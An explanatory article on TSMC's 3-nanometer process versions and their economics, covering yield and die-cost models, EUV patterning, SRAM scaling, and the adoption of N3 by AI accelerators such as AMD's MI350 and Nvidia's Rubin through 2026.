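# TSMC's 3-nanometer chip processes (N3B, N3E, N3P, N3X) and their use in AI accelerators

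## What a 3-nanometer process is and what decides the cost of a chip

N3 is the family of 3-nanometer chip-making processes from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Volume production began in December 2022. TSMC used the first version mainly for Apple's chips, and later versions for a large share of new AI accelerators, which are chips built mainly to train or run AI models. The process affects an accelerator's speed, power use and cost. By 2026, customers wanted more N3 wafers than TSMC could make, which limited the supply of accelerators.

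TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. It builds them on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimeters across. A wafer holds tens or hundreds of copies of one design, and each copy, once cut out, is called a die. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology together with its design rules, which set how small the shapes on a chip can be and how close together they can be placed. TSMC offers N3 for smartphones and for "high-performance computing", a category that includes AI accelerators, server processors and networking chips in the company's 2024 annual report.

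### What the "3 nanometers" refers to

The number in a node's name used to be a measurement. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, the journalist Samuel K. Moore traces it to two dimensions that were roughly equal through the 1970s and 1980s: the length of a transistor's gate and the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from one metal wire to the next. The two dimensions diverged in the mid-1990s, but the number in the name kept shrinking with each new node. Transistors of the 130-nanometer node had 70-nanometer gates, while Intel's 22-nanometer transistors of 2011 had 26-nanometer gates and a metal half-pitch of 40 nanometers.

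Engineers compare nodes by two other distances. The contacted gate pitch is the smallest distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch is the smallest distance between neighboring wires. Their product is a fair estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. TSMC published little of this for N3. At an engineering conference in December 2022, it presented one paper on the original process, N3B, with a gate pitch of 45 nanometers, and another on its successor, N3E, with a metal pitch of 23 nanometers. In *IEDM 2022*, Jones (2023) found it "very frustrating" that each paper gave only one of the two pitches. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) gives N3E's gate pitch as 48 nanometers.

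### Fins and exposures

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls whether current flows through a silicon channel. In older, flat transistors, the gate lay on top of the channel and controlled it less well as the channel got shorter. A FinFET stands the channel upright as a thin fin and puts the gate on three of its sides. This improves control and allows a shorter gate, though Jones notes that control is still weakest at the base of the fin. Designers can give a transistor more fins to carry more current, but this uses more area and power. N3 is TSMC's last leading-edge family to use FinFETs. Its successor, N2, forms the channel from thin horizontal sheets with the gate on all four sides.

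To make these structures, a lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask onto a light-sensitive film on the wafer. Later steps etch the pattern into the material below. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, lists a resolution of 13 nanometers for its standard models. Chipmakers use EUV machines for the most intricate layers and print the rest with older deep-ultraviolet machines.

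That resolution is a half-pitch, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, so at best the machine can print lines 26 nanometers apart in one exposure. *EUV Requirements Halved?* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) puts the practical limit at about 32 nanometers with the films and alignment of the time. The tightest wires on N3E are 23 nanometers apart, which is below both limits, so TSMC has to split their pattern between two masks and expose the wafer twice, a technique known as double patterning.

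The second exposure also adds other steps. Applied Materials (2023), which sells a machine meant to replace some double patterning, lists depositing and polishing films, applying and removing the light-sensitive layer, measuring, etching and cleaning. Patel and colleagues estimated that the second exposure doubles the lithography cost of that layer, that lithography made up about 35% of the cost of a 3-nanometer process, and that a single EUV machine cost close to $170 million. They also quote Applied Materials' estimate that one extra EUV pass adds about $70 per wafer in running costs, plus $350 million of equipment for a plant that starts 100,000 wafers a month. Spread over five years of full production, the equipment adds a little under $60 per wafer, bringing the total to roughly $130. These are a vendor's figures, and Patel and colleagues say that their own differ. WikiChip Fuse estimated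 that N3B needed 25 EUV layers, nearly 80% more than N5, TSMC's 5-nanometer family. James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, also attributes the higher cost of 3-nanometer manufacturing to repeated EUV patterning.

Double patterning can also lower yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. The two halves of the pattern must line up to within a few nanometers, and a misplaced shape can break a connection or short two wires together. A single exposure is usually better where it suffices, but it isn't always cheaper. An engineer at the design-software company Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV* that a single exposure at the limit of resolution may need more than twice the dose of light, which slows a very expensive machine.

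### Logic, SRAM and analog

A chip combines logic circuits, which do the computing; SRAM, the fast memory on the same die, which stores each bit in a cell of six transistors; and analog circuits, which handle continuous signals, for instance where data enters and leaves the chip. Not all of these shrink with the node. Logic became much denser from N5 to N3, but SRAM hardly did. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the densest SRAM cell covers 0.021 square micrometers on N5, 0.0199 on N3B and 0.021 again on N3E.

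SRAM cells are hard to shrink partly because reading a bit and writing one make opposite demands on the cell's transistors, engineers explain in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*. Designers have to balance these demands carefully, and random variations between transistors matter more as the transistors get smaller. Because SRAM shrinks less than logic, it takes up a growing part of the die. WikiChip Fuse estimated the effect for a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. On N5 the chip would measure 56 mm², with SRAM covering 22.5% of the area. On N3 the logic would shrink and the chip would measure 44 mm², but the SRAM would still cover the same 12.58 mm², now nearly 30% of the die. Accelerators that rely on large on-chip memories therefore gain least from moving to N3.

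Foundries compare nodes by speed at equal power, power at equal speed, and density, the number of transistors per unit of area. A designer can take the full gain in speed, the full gain in power, or part of each, but not both in full. TSMC reports that N3E offers about 20% more speed than N5 or over 30% less power, and about 1.6 times the logic density. The density figure covers only logic, which is just part of a chip. According to WikiChip Fuse, TSMC's reference mix for a whole chip is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog. If the logic becomes 1.6 times as dense and the other half of the chip stays the same size, the die shrinks by about 19%, compared with 37.5% for a die of pure logic.

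### What a good die costs

A foundry's customer pays for wafers, so the cost of a die depends on how many fit on a wafer and how many of those work. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, the number of whole dies is roughly

N ≈ π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second takes off the dies that the round edge cuts through. For the yield, the simplest model treats defects as specks that fall at random over the wafer with an average density D. A die of area A then catches A·D of them on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance that it catches none:

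Y = exp(−A·D)

The cost of a good die is the price of the wafer divided by N·Y, the number of good dies per wafer. For example, a $20,000 wafer could be used to make either 100 mm² phone chips or 800 mm² accelerator dies, which are close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once.

| Die | Dies per wafer | Defects per cm² | Yield | Good dies | Cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
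| Phone chip, 100 mm² | 640 | 0.5 | 61% | 388 | $52 |
| Phone chip, 100 mm² | 640 | 0.1 | 90% | 579 | $35 |
| Accelerator, 800 mm² | 64 | 0.5 | 2% | about 1 | about $17,000 |
| Accelerator, 800 mm² | 64 | 0.1 | 45% | 29 | about $695 |

When the defect density falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the phone chip becomes a third cheaper, while the accelerator die costs about one twenty-fifth as much as before. Because yield falls exponentially with die area, a process that is still full of defects can be tolerable for a phone maker but hopeless for anyone who wants a very large die. Even at the lower density, the accelerator die costs twenty times as much as the phone chip, with eight times the area.

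The inputs here are assumptions chosen for round arithmetic, not TSMC figures, but they seem plausible. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips assembled from several dies, uses 0.5 defects per cm² for 3-nanometer silicon in most of its studies, and notes that immature processes have more defects than mature ones. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) cites a lower figure, 0.09 per cm², for a 7-nanometer process. The assumed wafer price comes to about $0.28 per square millimeter, compared with $0.29 in *CATCH*.

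The same model gives 0.25 for 5-nanometer silicon. A chip with TSMC's reference mix of circuits would be 19% smaller on N3E than on N5, but each square millimeter would cost 16% more. The chip would therefore cost about 6% less before any difference in yield, and for a large die, a somewhat higher defect density on N3E would eliminate that saving. On these numbers, the case for moving to N3E depends on speed and power.

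The Poisson formula underestimates the yield of large dies because real defects tend to cluster, and several defects on one die spoil only that die. Cost models therefore often use the negative binomial formula, Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α at 10, the value used with the 7-nanometer figure above, the yield of the accelerator die at 0.5 defects per cm² rises from 1.8% to about 3.5%. A good die would then cost about $9,000, which is still far too much. At 0.1 defects per cm², the correction makes little difference.

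Recovering flawed dies helps much more. An accelerator is mostly identical computing blocks, so its maker can include more than the product needs, switch off any defective block, and sell the rest as a working chip. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) calls the resulting yield the effective yield under redundancy. Suppose these blocks cover three quarters of the 800 mm² die and the product can spare one of them. In the Poisson model, with 0.1 defects per cm², 45% of dies have no defect and another 36% have exactly one. Three quarters of the single-defect dies can be saved, which raises the usable yield to 72% and cuts the cost to about $435. At 0.5 defects per cm², the same design yields only 7%, because the average die has four defects. Real accelerators can often spare more than one block, so their usable yields are higher than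 the simple formula implies, but redundancy works well only when the process has fairly few defects.

Designers can also reduce the cost by making the die smaller. *Mozart* (2025) presents a framework for designing chips out of small dies called chiplets. Yield falls as area grows, so cost rises faster than area, and several small dies can be cheaper than one large one. For a system of about 800 mm², *CATCH* found that the best arrangement was nine 88 mm² dies at 3 nanometers and four 200 mm² dies at 40 nanometers, where silicon is cheap. Joining the dies takes up area and adds packaging costs.

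An accelerator's SRAM holds only a small part of the data that a large AI model uses, so the accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside it. This requires elaborate packaging. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, joins accelerator dies and HBM in one unit. HBM and CoWoS both add to the cost, and a shortage of either can delay an accelerator even after its N3 die is finished.

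A chip also has costs before production begins: design software, licensed circuit blocks, prototypes, and masks. Double patterning adds to these costs because it requires more masks. *Mozart* divides the total upfront cost by the number of chips sold and adds the result to the cost of making each chip. When few chips are sold, the upfront cost per chip can outweigh all the other costs.

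## From N3B to N3E, N3P and N3X, 2022 to 2025

### N3B and the missed iPhone

TSMC's newest nodes usually debut in iPhones. N5 did in late 2020, and N3 was due to follow in the 2022 models, according to *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022), but TSMC missed that date. In 2021 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that N3 was three to four months behind N5's pace because the process and the customers' designs were both very complicated. Production would start in the second half of 2022, but Wei didn't expect revenue until early 2023 because N3 wafers take so long to make. *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* (SemiAnalysis, 2021) concluded that this was too late for the 2022 iPhone. Apple's first N3 phones, the iPhone 15 Pro models, went on sale in September 2023.

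Sources disagree on whether this was a delay. McLellan (2023), writing in *IEDM* for the design-software company Cadence, says the schedule did not slip, since TSMC had always promised production in the second half of 2022. TSMC (2022) announced volume production on December 29, just within that period. Jones judges N3 at least six months late because the time from trial production to phones in stores was clearly longer than for N5. A phone maker that launches once a year can miss a whole product generation if a process is six months late.

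N3B was hard to make for reasons beyond its EUV layers. Arete Research, an investment research firm, estimated that Apple's A17 phone chip needed 82 mask layers and that a wafer took four months to make, according to MacDailyNews' *TSMC struggles to fabricate enough 3nm Apple Silicon chips* (2023). N3B's gates are only 45 nanometers apart, so a contact, the metal plug that connects a transistor to the wiring, can easily touch the neighboring gate and cause a short. TSMC therefore covered each gate with an insulating cap. WikiChip Fuse reports that with the cap, a contact can sit up to 3 nanometers out of place with little effect on leakage. Even so, *TSMC Readies Five 3nm Process Technologies, Adds FinFlex For Design Flexibility* (Shilov, 2022) described N3B's process window, the range of manufacturing settings that give a working chip, as relatively narrow.

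TSMC at first promised that its 3-nanometer process would have 1.2 times the SRAM density of N5, but the SRAM cell it presented in December 2022 was only 5% smaller than N5's.

### How many N3B chips worked

TSMC has described N3B's yield without giving a figure. The December 2022 announcement mentioned "good yields", and the chairman, Mark Liu, called the yield comparable to that of the 5-nanometer process, according to The Sun Daily's *TSMC starts volume production of 3NM chips* (2022). In April 2023 Wei again spoke of "high-volume production with good yield", according to MacRumors' *TSMC Struggling to Make Enough 3-Nanometer Chips for Apple* (2023).

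Three outside estimates of the yield in 2023 range from 55% to 80%, none with a published method. In January, Jones wrote that people mentioned yields of 60% to 80%. In April, Brett Simpson of Arete put the yield of Apple's A17 and M3 at about 55%, rising by five or more percentage points each quarter. In August, the news site The Information reported about 70%, according to TechNode's *TSMC to eat costs of defective 3nm chips under new agreement* (2023). At Simpson's pace, the yield would have been a little over 60% by then, not far from The Information's figure.

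These yields are for small dies. Arete expected the A17 to measure 100 to 110 mm². Under the Poisson formula, a 55% yield on a die that size implies about 0.57 defects per square centimeter, and a 70% yield implies about 0.34. At those densities, only 1% and 7% of 800 mm² accelerator dies, respectively, would be free of defects. Simpson considered 55% healthy at that stage of N3's development.

### Apple's terms

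Simpson expected Apple to pay only for "known good die", or dies that had passed testing, rather than for whole wafers as most customers do. This arrangement would last for the first three or four quarters of N3 production, and Apple would move to ordinary wafer prices in the first half of 2024. In August 2023 The Information described a "sweetheart deal" in which TSMC bore the cost of the defects. TechNode, summarizing the report, put Apple's potential saving in the billions of dollars.

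The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo disagreed. Cult of Mac's *Apple's sweetheart deal with TSMC isn't as sweet as we thought* reported Kuo's claim that Apple had always bought finished chips and that TSMC added most of the cost of defective chips to the price of each good one. In both accounts Apple paid per working chip, but they differ over how much of the loss TSMC recovered through the price, which neither company disclosed.

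By Arete's figures, about 620 A17 dies fit on a wafer, so roughly 340 would work at a yield of 55% and 430 at 70%. A customer paying by the wafer would have paid 27% more per working chip at the lower yield. If Apple and TSMC fixed the price per chip in advance, TSMC carried the risk of a low yield. MacRumors' *TSMC Not Charging Apple for Defective 3nm Chips* (2023) points out that TSMC also benefits, because orders as large as Apple's help it learn faster how to improve a new node.

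### Intel as a second customer

Shilov (2024) wrote in May 2024 that Apple had been N3B's only major customer, but that soon changed. Intel had planned to be among the first users, with a 3-nanometer graphics die for its Meteor Lake PC processors. The market-research firm TrendForce reported that Intel postponed this die from 2022 to the end of 2023 (EE Times, 2022). Meteor Lake eventually came out with no N3 silicon, and its dies were made on Intel's own process and older TSMC nodes.

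Intel's Lunar Lake laptop processors used N3B for the whole compute die, which holds the processor cores, according to *Intel Unveils Lunar Lake Architecture* (Bonshor, 2024). Intel's specifications for one of these processors list "TSMC N3B" and a launch in the third quarter of 2024. The Arrow Lake desktop processors followed in October with an N3B compute die of about 115 mm², according to heise online's *Core Ultra 200S*. Asked about Lunar Lake, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said that TSMC had "a better process technology at that point in time", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Intel's latest processor is made by its biggest manufacturing rival* (2024). N3B therefore had at least two large customers, but Apple was almost the only one until the second half of 2024. The Arrow Lake die was also barely larger than a phone chip, so it is weak evidence of how N3B would have served the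 makers of large accelerators.

### N3E, a partial redesign

Wei announced N3E in October 2021 as a version of N3 with a wider manufacturing window, mostly similar design rules and a similar cost. The process TSMC presented in December 2022 differed from N3 more than that description suggested. WikiChip Fuse treats N3B and N3E as separate lineages with "wildly different design rules". N3E's gates are slightly farther apart, and WikiChip Fuse found no sign of N3B's insulating caps. Circuit blocks designed for N3B do not work on N3E, so customers had to either redesign them for N3E or wait for N3E before starting. Most waited, according to Byrne's *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node*.

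The main change was in lithography. TSMC said that it had replaced double patterning with single EUV exposures on three critical layers. WikiChip Fuse infers that the change applies to both the wires and the vertical connections between them, and that it removes six exposures. Patel and Ahmad count 19 EUV layers on N3E and 25 on N3B, also a difference of six. Where EUV machines limit output, the same machines could therefore process nearly a third more wafers on N3E than on N3B.

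Shilov (2023), in *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*, reports from data by SemiAnalysis and the investment bank China Renaissance that N3E uses no EUV double patterning at all. This is hard to reconcile with N3E's tightest wires, which are too close together for a standard EUV machine to print in one exposure. Either those wires still need two exposures, or TSMC makes them by some other method with extra steps. Byrne writes only that N3E has fewer double-patterned layers, which seems safer.

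The relaxed spacing reduced density. TSMC lists N3E at 1.6 times the logic density of N5 and N3B at 1.7 times, so the same logic takes up about 6% more area on N3E. Judging by TSMC's numbers, the increase in die size seems modest, although the analyst Mehdi Hosseini, quoted by AppleInsider, said that looser design rules had led to "a much higher die size". The SRAM cell went back to its N5 size, which Patel and Ahmad attribute to yield.

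N3E is better than N3B in speed and power. TSMC advertises N3E as 18% faster than N5 at equal power, or as using 32% less power at equal speed, compared with 10–15% and 25–30% for N3B. TSMC's December 2022 announcement marked the start of N3B production, but its figures of 1.6 times the logic density and 30–35% less power fit N3E.

Comparing N3E with N5 also makes its gains look larger, because by the time N3E arrived, customers could use N4P, an improved member of the N5 family. Shilov (2022) lists N4P as 11% faster than N5 or 22% lower in power. If TSMC's percentages can be combined, N3E would be only about 6% faster than N4P, or use about 13% less power.

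N3E entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2023. In May 2024 TSMC said that its defect density matched that of N5 at the same age, but again gave no absolute number. An undated slide, described in Tom's Hardware's *Leaked TSMC Slide Shows N3E Yields Progressing Ahead of Plan*, gave a yield of about 80% for test chips. By June 2025 the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz had reported that TSMC's 3-nanometer yield was near 90%, according to MSN's *Samsung Foundry Struggles With 3nm Yields at 50%* (2025). If that figure refers to a phone chip of 100 mm², it implies about 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the lower of the two densities in the earlier cost table. The report does not specify the die or the version of N3, so this is only a rough indication of how much the process had improved since N3B.

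### FinFlex

Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made groups of transistors that each perform one function, such as combining two bits or storing one. The same cell comes in versions with different numbers of fins. On earlier nodes, a designer had to choose one version for a whole block of the chip, such as a processor core. FinFlex, which TSMC introduced with N3, lets designers mix rows of different versions within a block. They can use faster cells with more fins in the few paths that limit the clock speed, and cells with fewer fins elsewhere to save area and power.

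TSMC offers three combinations of cell rows. Alternating rows of two-fin and one-fin cells (called 2-1) are 1.56 times as dense as two-fin cells on N5, according to Jones. Two-fin rows throughout (2-2) are 1.39 times as dense, so they take up about 28% less area. Three-fin rows with two-fin rows (3-2) are the fastest, with a speed gain ten percentage points larger than that of 2-2, but WikiChip Fuse reports that they save only half as much area as 2-2. TSMC's advertised density gain of 1.6 times therefore applies to the 2-1 combination, and a chip designed for high speed gains much less density from the move to N3.

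### What the density was worth

For its reference mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, known as a "mixed" chip, TSMC puts N3E at 1.3 times the density of N5, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* (2025). The figure follows directly if the percentages describe the finished N3E chip. Suppose that chip measures 100 mm². Its 50 mm² of logic would have needed 80 mm² on N5, while the SRAM and analog circuits would have needed the same 50 mm² as before. The N5 version would thus measure 130 mm²:

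0.5 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.3

The earlier calculation applied the percentages to the N5 chip instead, giving a 19% reduction in area, or a density gain of 1.23 times. The gain of 1.3 times is higher because it implies an original chip with more logic, about 62% of its area.

Patel and Ahmad argued that even N3E's density gain was barely worth its price. They estimated that an N3E wafer cost about 35% more than an N5 wafer. An Arm processor core built with 2-1 cells was about 56% denser, so the cost per transistor fell by about 13%, which they considered the weakest improvement from any major node in more than 50 years. At the same wafer cost, the mixed chip's density gain of 1.3 times would raise the cost per transistor by about 4%, and the lower gain of 1.23 times would raise it by about 10%.

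The weak point in this calculation is the 35% wafer premium. WikiChip Fuse gives a cost increase of 36%, but that appears to be just the ratio of N3E's 19 EUV layers to N5's 14. If so, it describes lithography rather than the whole wafer and does not confirm Patel and Ahmad's estimate. The cost model *CATCH* has a premium of only 16%, which would make the mixed chip 6% to 11% cheaper. The chip breaks even at a premium of 23% to 30%, between the two estimates. Patel and Ahmad were right that the margin was thin, but whether a typical chip became slightly cheaper or slightly more expensive depended on the wafer price its maker had negotiated. This comparison leaves out design costs and early yields, which favored staying on N5.

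Because SRAM cells were no smaller on N3E than on N5, McLellan concluded that it made no sense to put a large SRAM cache on an N3E processor die. McLellan thought it better to make the SRAM as a separate die on the cheaper N5 and join the two in one package. SRAM cells shrank again in the next generation, N2, to about 0.0175 square micrometers, according to SemiWiki, some 17% smaller than on N5 and N3E.

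### N3P and N3X

N3P is an optical shrink of N3E. TSMC adjusts the lithography so that the same layout prints about 2% smaller in each direction, which raises density by 4%. TSMC also improved the transistors, which run 5% faster at the same leakage (the current that flows through a transistor when it is switched off) or use 5–10% less power at the same speed.

These gains are small, but N3P keeps N3E's design rules, so customers can reuse circuit blocks designed for N3E. TSMC said in 2024 that N3P's yield was close to N3E's and that it expected most new N3 designs to use N3P. Production began in the fourth quarter of that year. The combined gains over N4P are about 12% more speed or 17–22% less power, which gave customers a stronger reason to move than N3E alone had.

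Shilov (2023) expected N3P's optical shrink to make both SRAM and logic smaller. That is plausible, but N4 was also partly an optical shrink, and Patel and Ahmad report that its SRAM cell stayed the same size as N5's. TSMC had not given an SRAM cell size for N3P when it announced these gains.

N3X is for chips that need the highest clock speeds. It tolerates 1.2 volts, which is very high for a 3-nanometer process, and is 5% faster than N3P. In 2023 TSMC projected that N3X would have up to 250% more leakage than N3P, or three and a half times as much. TSMC now describes the increase as "minor". The two descriptions can both be correct if the larger number applies only at the full 1.2 volts, as Tom's Hardware's account suggests. Designers who do not need the extra speed can replace 3-2 cells with two-fin cells, which makes the design 9% smaller than on N3P at the same speed.

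TSMC lists N3X as in volume production since 2025. The only product linked to it by name is Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme, a laptop processor that reaches 5 gigahertz on one or two cores. Sohail's *Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme Reportedly Utilizes TSMC's 3nm N3X Process* attributes this identification to the analysis firm Moor Insights & Strategy. Qualcomm did not specify the version of N3 in its launch announcement.

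The table compares the four versions. Speed, power and density are TSMC's advertised figures, and the EUV counts are outside estimates.

| | N3B | N3E | N3P | N3X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume production | December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2025 |
| Baseline for the gains below | N5 | N5 | N3E | N3P |
| Speed at equal power | +10–15% | +18% | +5% (at equal leakage) | +5% |
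| Power at equal speed | −25–30% | −32% | −5–10% | −7% |
| Logic density | 1.7× | 1.6× | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Mixed-chip density | No figure | 1.3× | 1.04× | Same, or 1.10× at equal speed |
| SRAM cell | 0.0199 µm² | 0.021 µm² | No figure | No figure |
| EUV layers | Up to 25 | Up to 19 | No figure | No figure |
| Reuse of earlier N3 designs | First version | No, N3B designs need redoing | Yes, from N3E | No clear statement |
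| Products or expected use | Apple A17 Pro and M3; Intel Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake | Apple M4 | Most new N3 designs, as TSMC forecast in 2024 | Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme (reported) |

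## AI accelerators move to N3, 2024 to 2026

Apple's first N3 phones went on sale in September 2023, but the main AI accelerators stayed on N5-class processes for another two to three years. Nvidia lists TSMC's 4N process for its Hopper graphics processors (GPUs) and 4NP, which it describes as "custom-built", for the Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs that followed. Both processes are 4-nanometer members of the N5 family. AMD moved its accelerators to N3 in 2025, and Nvidia did so in the second half of 2026.

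### Why accelerators came late

Nvidia builds its GPUs from dies about as large as a lithography machine can expose, with one in each Hopper GPU and two in each Blackwell. At the yields analysts estimated for N3B in 2023, almost no dies that large would have been free of defects, and most would have had too many defects for spare blocks to help much. Yield became a much smaller obstacle as the process matured. Based on the figure reported for mid-2025, almost half of such dies would have had no defects.

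Design schedules probably explain much of the remaining delay. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said that developing a technology and a product, preparing the capacity and reaching high volume takes more than five years. Reaching high volume took Nvidia about a year with Rubin, its first GPU on N3. According to press reports collected by TrendForce, Nvidia had taped out Rubin (sent the finished design to TSMC) before October 2025, and it recorded its first large Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in October 2026. On the same schedule, the design for a GPU sold in late 2024, such as Blackwell, had to reach TSMC in 2023. For most of that year, N3B was the only 3-nanometer process in volume production, and Nvidia would have had to redo any N3B design for N3E.

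AMD's MI350 accelerators, which came out about a year before Rubin, each use eight small compute dies. Each die has 36 compute units, but AMD activates only 32, leaving four spare. The small dies and spare units fit the yield explanation, but AMD had already used small compute dies on N5 in the previous generation, so it did not adopt them just to reach N3 early.

Cost per transistor and SRAM density made the move to N3 less worthwhile, but they don't seem to have been decisive. A typical mixed chip cost about as much on N3E as on N5, and its SRAM took up just as much area. AMD avoided the SRAM problem by keeping the largest cache on separate dies, together with the memory controllers and interconnects. These dies use N6, a much older process, because their functions "do not benefit from the latest process technology".

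Nvidia could also raise performance without moving to N3. Hopper performs up to 2 petaflops, or 2 million billion operations per second, on 8-bit numbers. Blackwell, which is still in the N5 family, reaches 5 petaflops on 8-bit numbers and 10 on 4-bit numbers, which Hopper's hardware does not support. Blackwell's 4-bit rate is five times Hopper's best rate, mainly because Blackwell has twice as many dies and uses a number format half as wide. Blackwell Ultra then raised the 4-bit rate to 15 petaflops on the same 4NP process. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* attributes this increase to Nvidia replacing some higher-precision units with more 4-bit ones. Because Nvidia could get these gains on a mature process, it had less reason to risk moving its largest product to N3.

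### The accelerators on N3

AMD's documentation names N3P for the MI350's compute dies, which sit on two N6 dies. Eight stacks of HBM surround them. The market-research firm TechInsights described the accelerators as on the market on August 1, 2025, less than a year after N3P entered volume production.

Information about Rubin's manufacturing process comes from the trade press. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists TSMC's 3-nanometer process, and TechSpot's *Next-gen Nvidia Rubin prototypes begin testing with leap to chiplet design* specifies N3P, with CoWoS-L, a version of CoWoS packaging. Nvidia sells Rubin mainly in racks that combine 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 of its Vera processors. Press reports say Vera also uses a 3-nanometer process, but they don't name the version.

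Nvidia launched the Rubin platform on January 5, 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). Sales in the first quarter of shipments were $20 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), about 17% of the company's revenue. By mid-November, racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius (TMTPost, *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*). On December 1, Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, said the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) converts this to about 72,000 GPUs. Nvidia calls the Rubin ramp the fastest in its history.

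The large cloud companies also design custom accelerators. TrendForce expects TSMC to make Google's TPU v7 and v8 and Amazon's Trainium3 on its 3-nanometer process. It forecast that AI would take 36% of 3-nanometer capacity in 2026, up from 5% in 2025. Amazon describes Trainium3 as a 3-nanometer chip, and Microsoft describes its Maia 200 the same way. The version of N3 these chips use is less certain than the version AMD's accelerators use.

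The table lists the AMD and Nvidia chips, including AMD's MI455X, which uses N3 only in part. The die counts leave out HBM.

| Chip | Process | Dies per package | Transistors | Launch and shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI350 series | N3P for compute, N6 for the rest | 8 compute, 2 I/O | 185 billion | On the market by August 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | N3P (reported) | 2 compute, plus I/O dies (reported) | 336 billion | Launched January 2026; first large sales August–October 2026 |
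| Nvidia Vera CPU | 3-nanometer, version unknown (reported) | 6 | 227 billion | As for Rubin |
| AMD MI455X | N2 for compute, N3 for other dies | 8 compute, 4 others (reported) | 320 billion | Launched July 2026 |

### How much of Rubin's gain comes from N3

Comparing Nvidia's Rubin with Blackwell helps show what N3 adds because both have the same basic layout, with two compute dies near the maximum size and eight stacks of HBM.

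| | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 4NP | 4NP | N3P (reported) |
| Transistors | 208 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| 4-bit rate, dense | 10 petaflops | 15 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
| 4-bit rate, sparse | 20 petaflops | 20 petaflops | 50 petaflops |
| 8-bit rate, dense | 5 petaflops | 5 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops |
| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
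| HBM bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 1,200 W | 1,400 W | 1,800 W, or 2,300 W (reported) |

A sparse rate assumes that the chip can skip some of the arithmetic because many values are zero, while a dense rate counts only operations that the chip performs. Nvidia advertises Rubin as five times as fast as Blackwell at inference, the running of a finished model. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* pointed out that the sparse figures give only 2.5 times, and suggested that Nvidia had compared Rubin with a single Blackwell die. More likely, Nvidia compared Rubin's sparse rate with Blackwell's dense one. A footnote in Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet identifies Rubin's 50 petaflops as sparse, and Nvidia's table gives 10 petaflops as the dense rate of the two-die Blackwell. By dense rate, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell and 2.3 times as fast as Blackwell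 Ultra.

valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, a Korean engineering commentary, splits the factor of 3.5 into three parts. Rubin has 224 streaming multiprocessors, the repeated computing blocks of an Nvidia GPU, where Blackwell has 160. The Tensor Cores inside each block, which multiply matrices, do twice as much work per clock cycle. The clock itself runs 25% faster, at 2.38 gigahertz instead of 1.90:

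1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5

Nvidia confirms the 224 multiprocessors and the doubled Tensor Core throughput. The clock speeds come from the commentary, not Nvidia, but taking out the other two factors leaves an increase of about 25%.

If Nvidia had moved Blackwell to N3P without changing the design, its dense 4-bit rate would have risen from 10 petaflops to roughly 12 or 13 within the same 1,200 watts. By TSMC's published figures, N3P uses 17–22% less power than N4P at the same speed. The estimate assumes that Blackwell's 4NP process performs like TSMC's standard N4P.

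With a larger power budget, Nvidia could have filled the same two dies with more computing blocks. N3P is about 1.35 times as dense as N5 for a mixed chip and 1.66 times as dense for pure logic. Increasing the number of blocks by those ratios and running each block 12% faster would deliver 15 to 19 petaflops and draw roughly 1,600 to 2,000 watts. Doubling the work per Tensor Core then gives 30 to 37 petaflops, a range that includes Rubin's 35. On this estimate, N3P multiplies performance by 1.2 to 1.3 at constant power, or by 1.5 to 1.9 if the power budget also grows, and the redesigned Tensor Cores double it.

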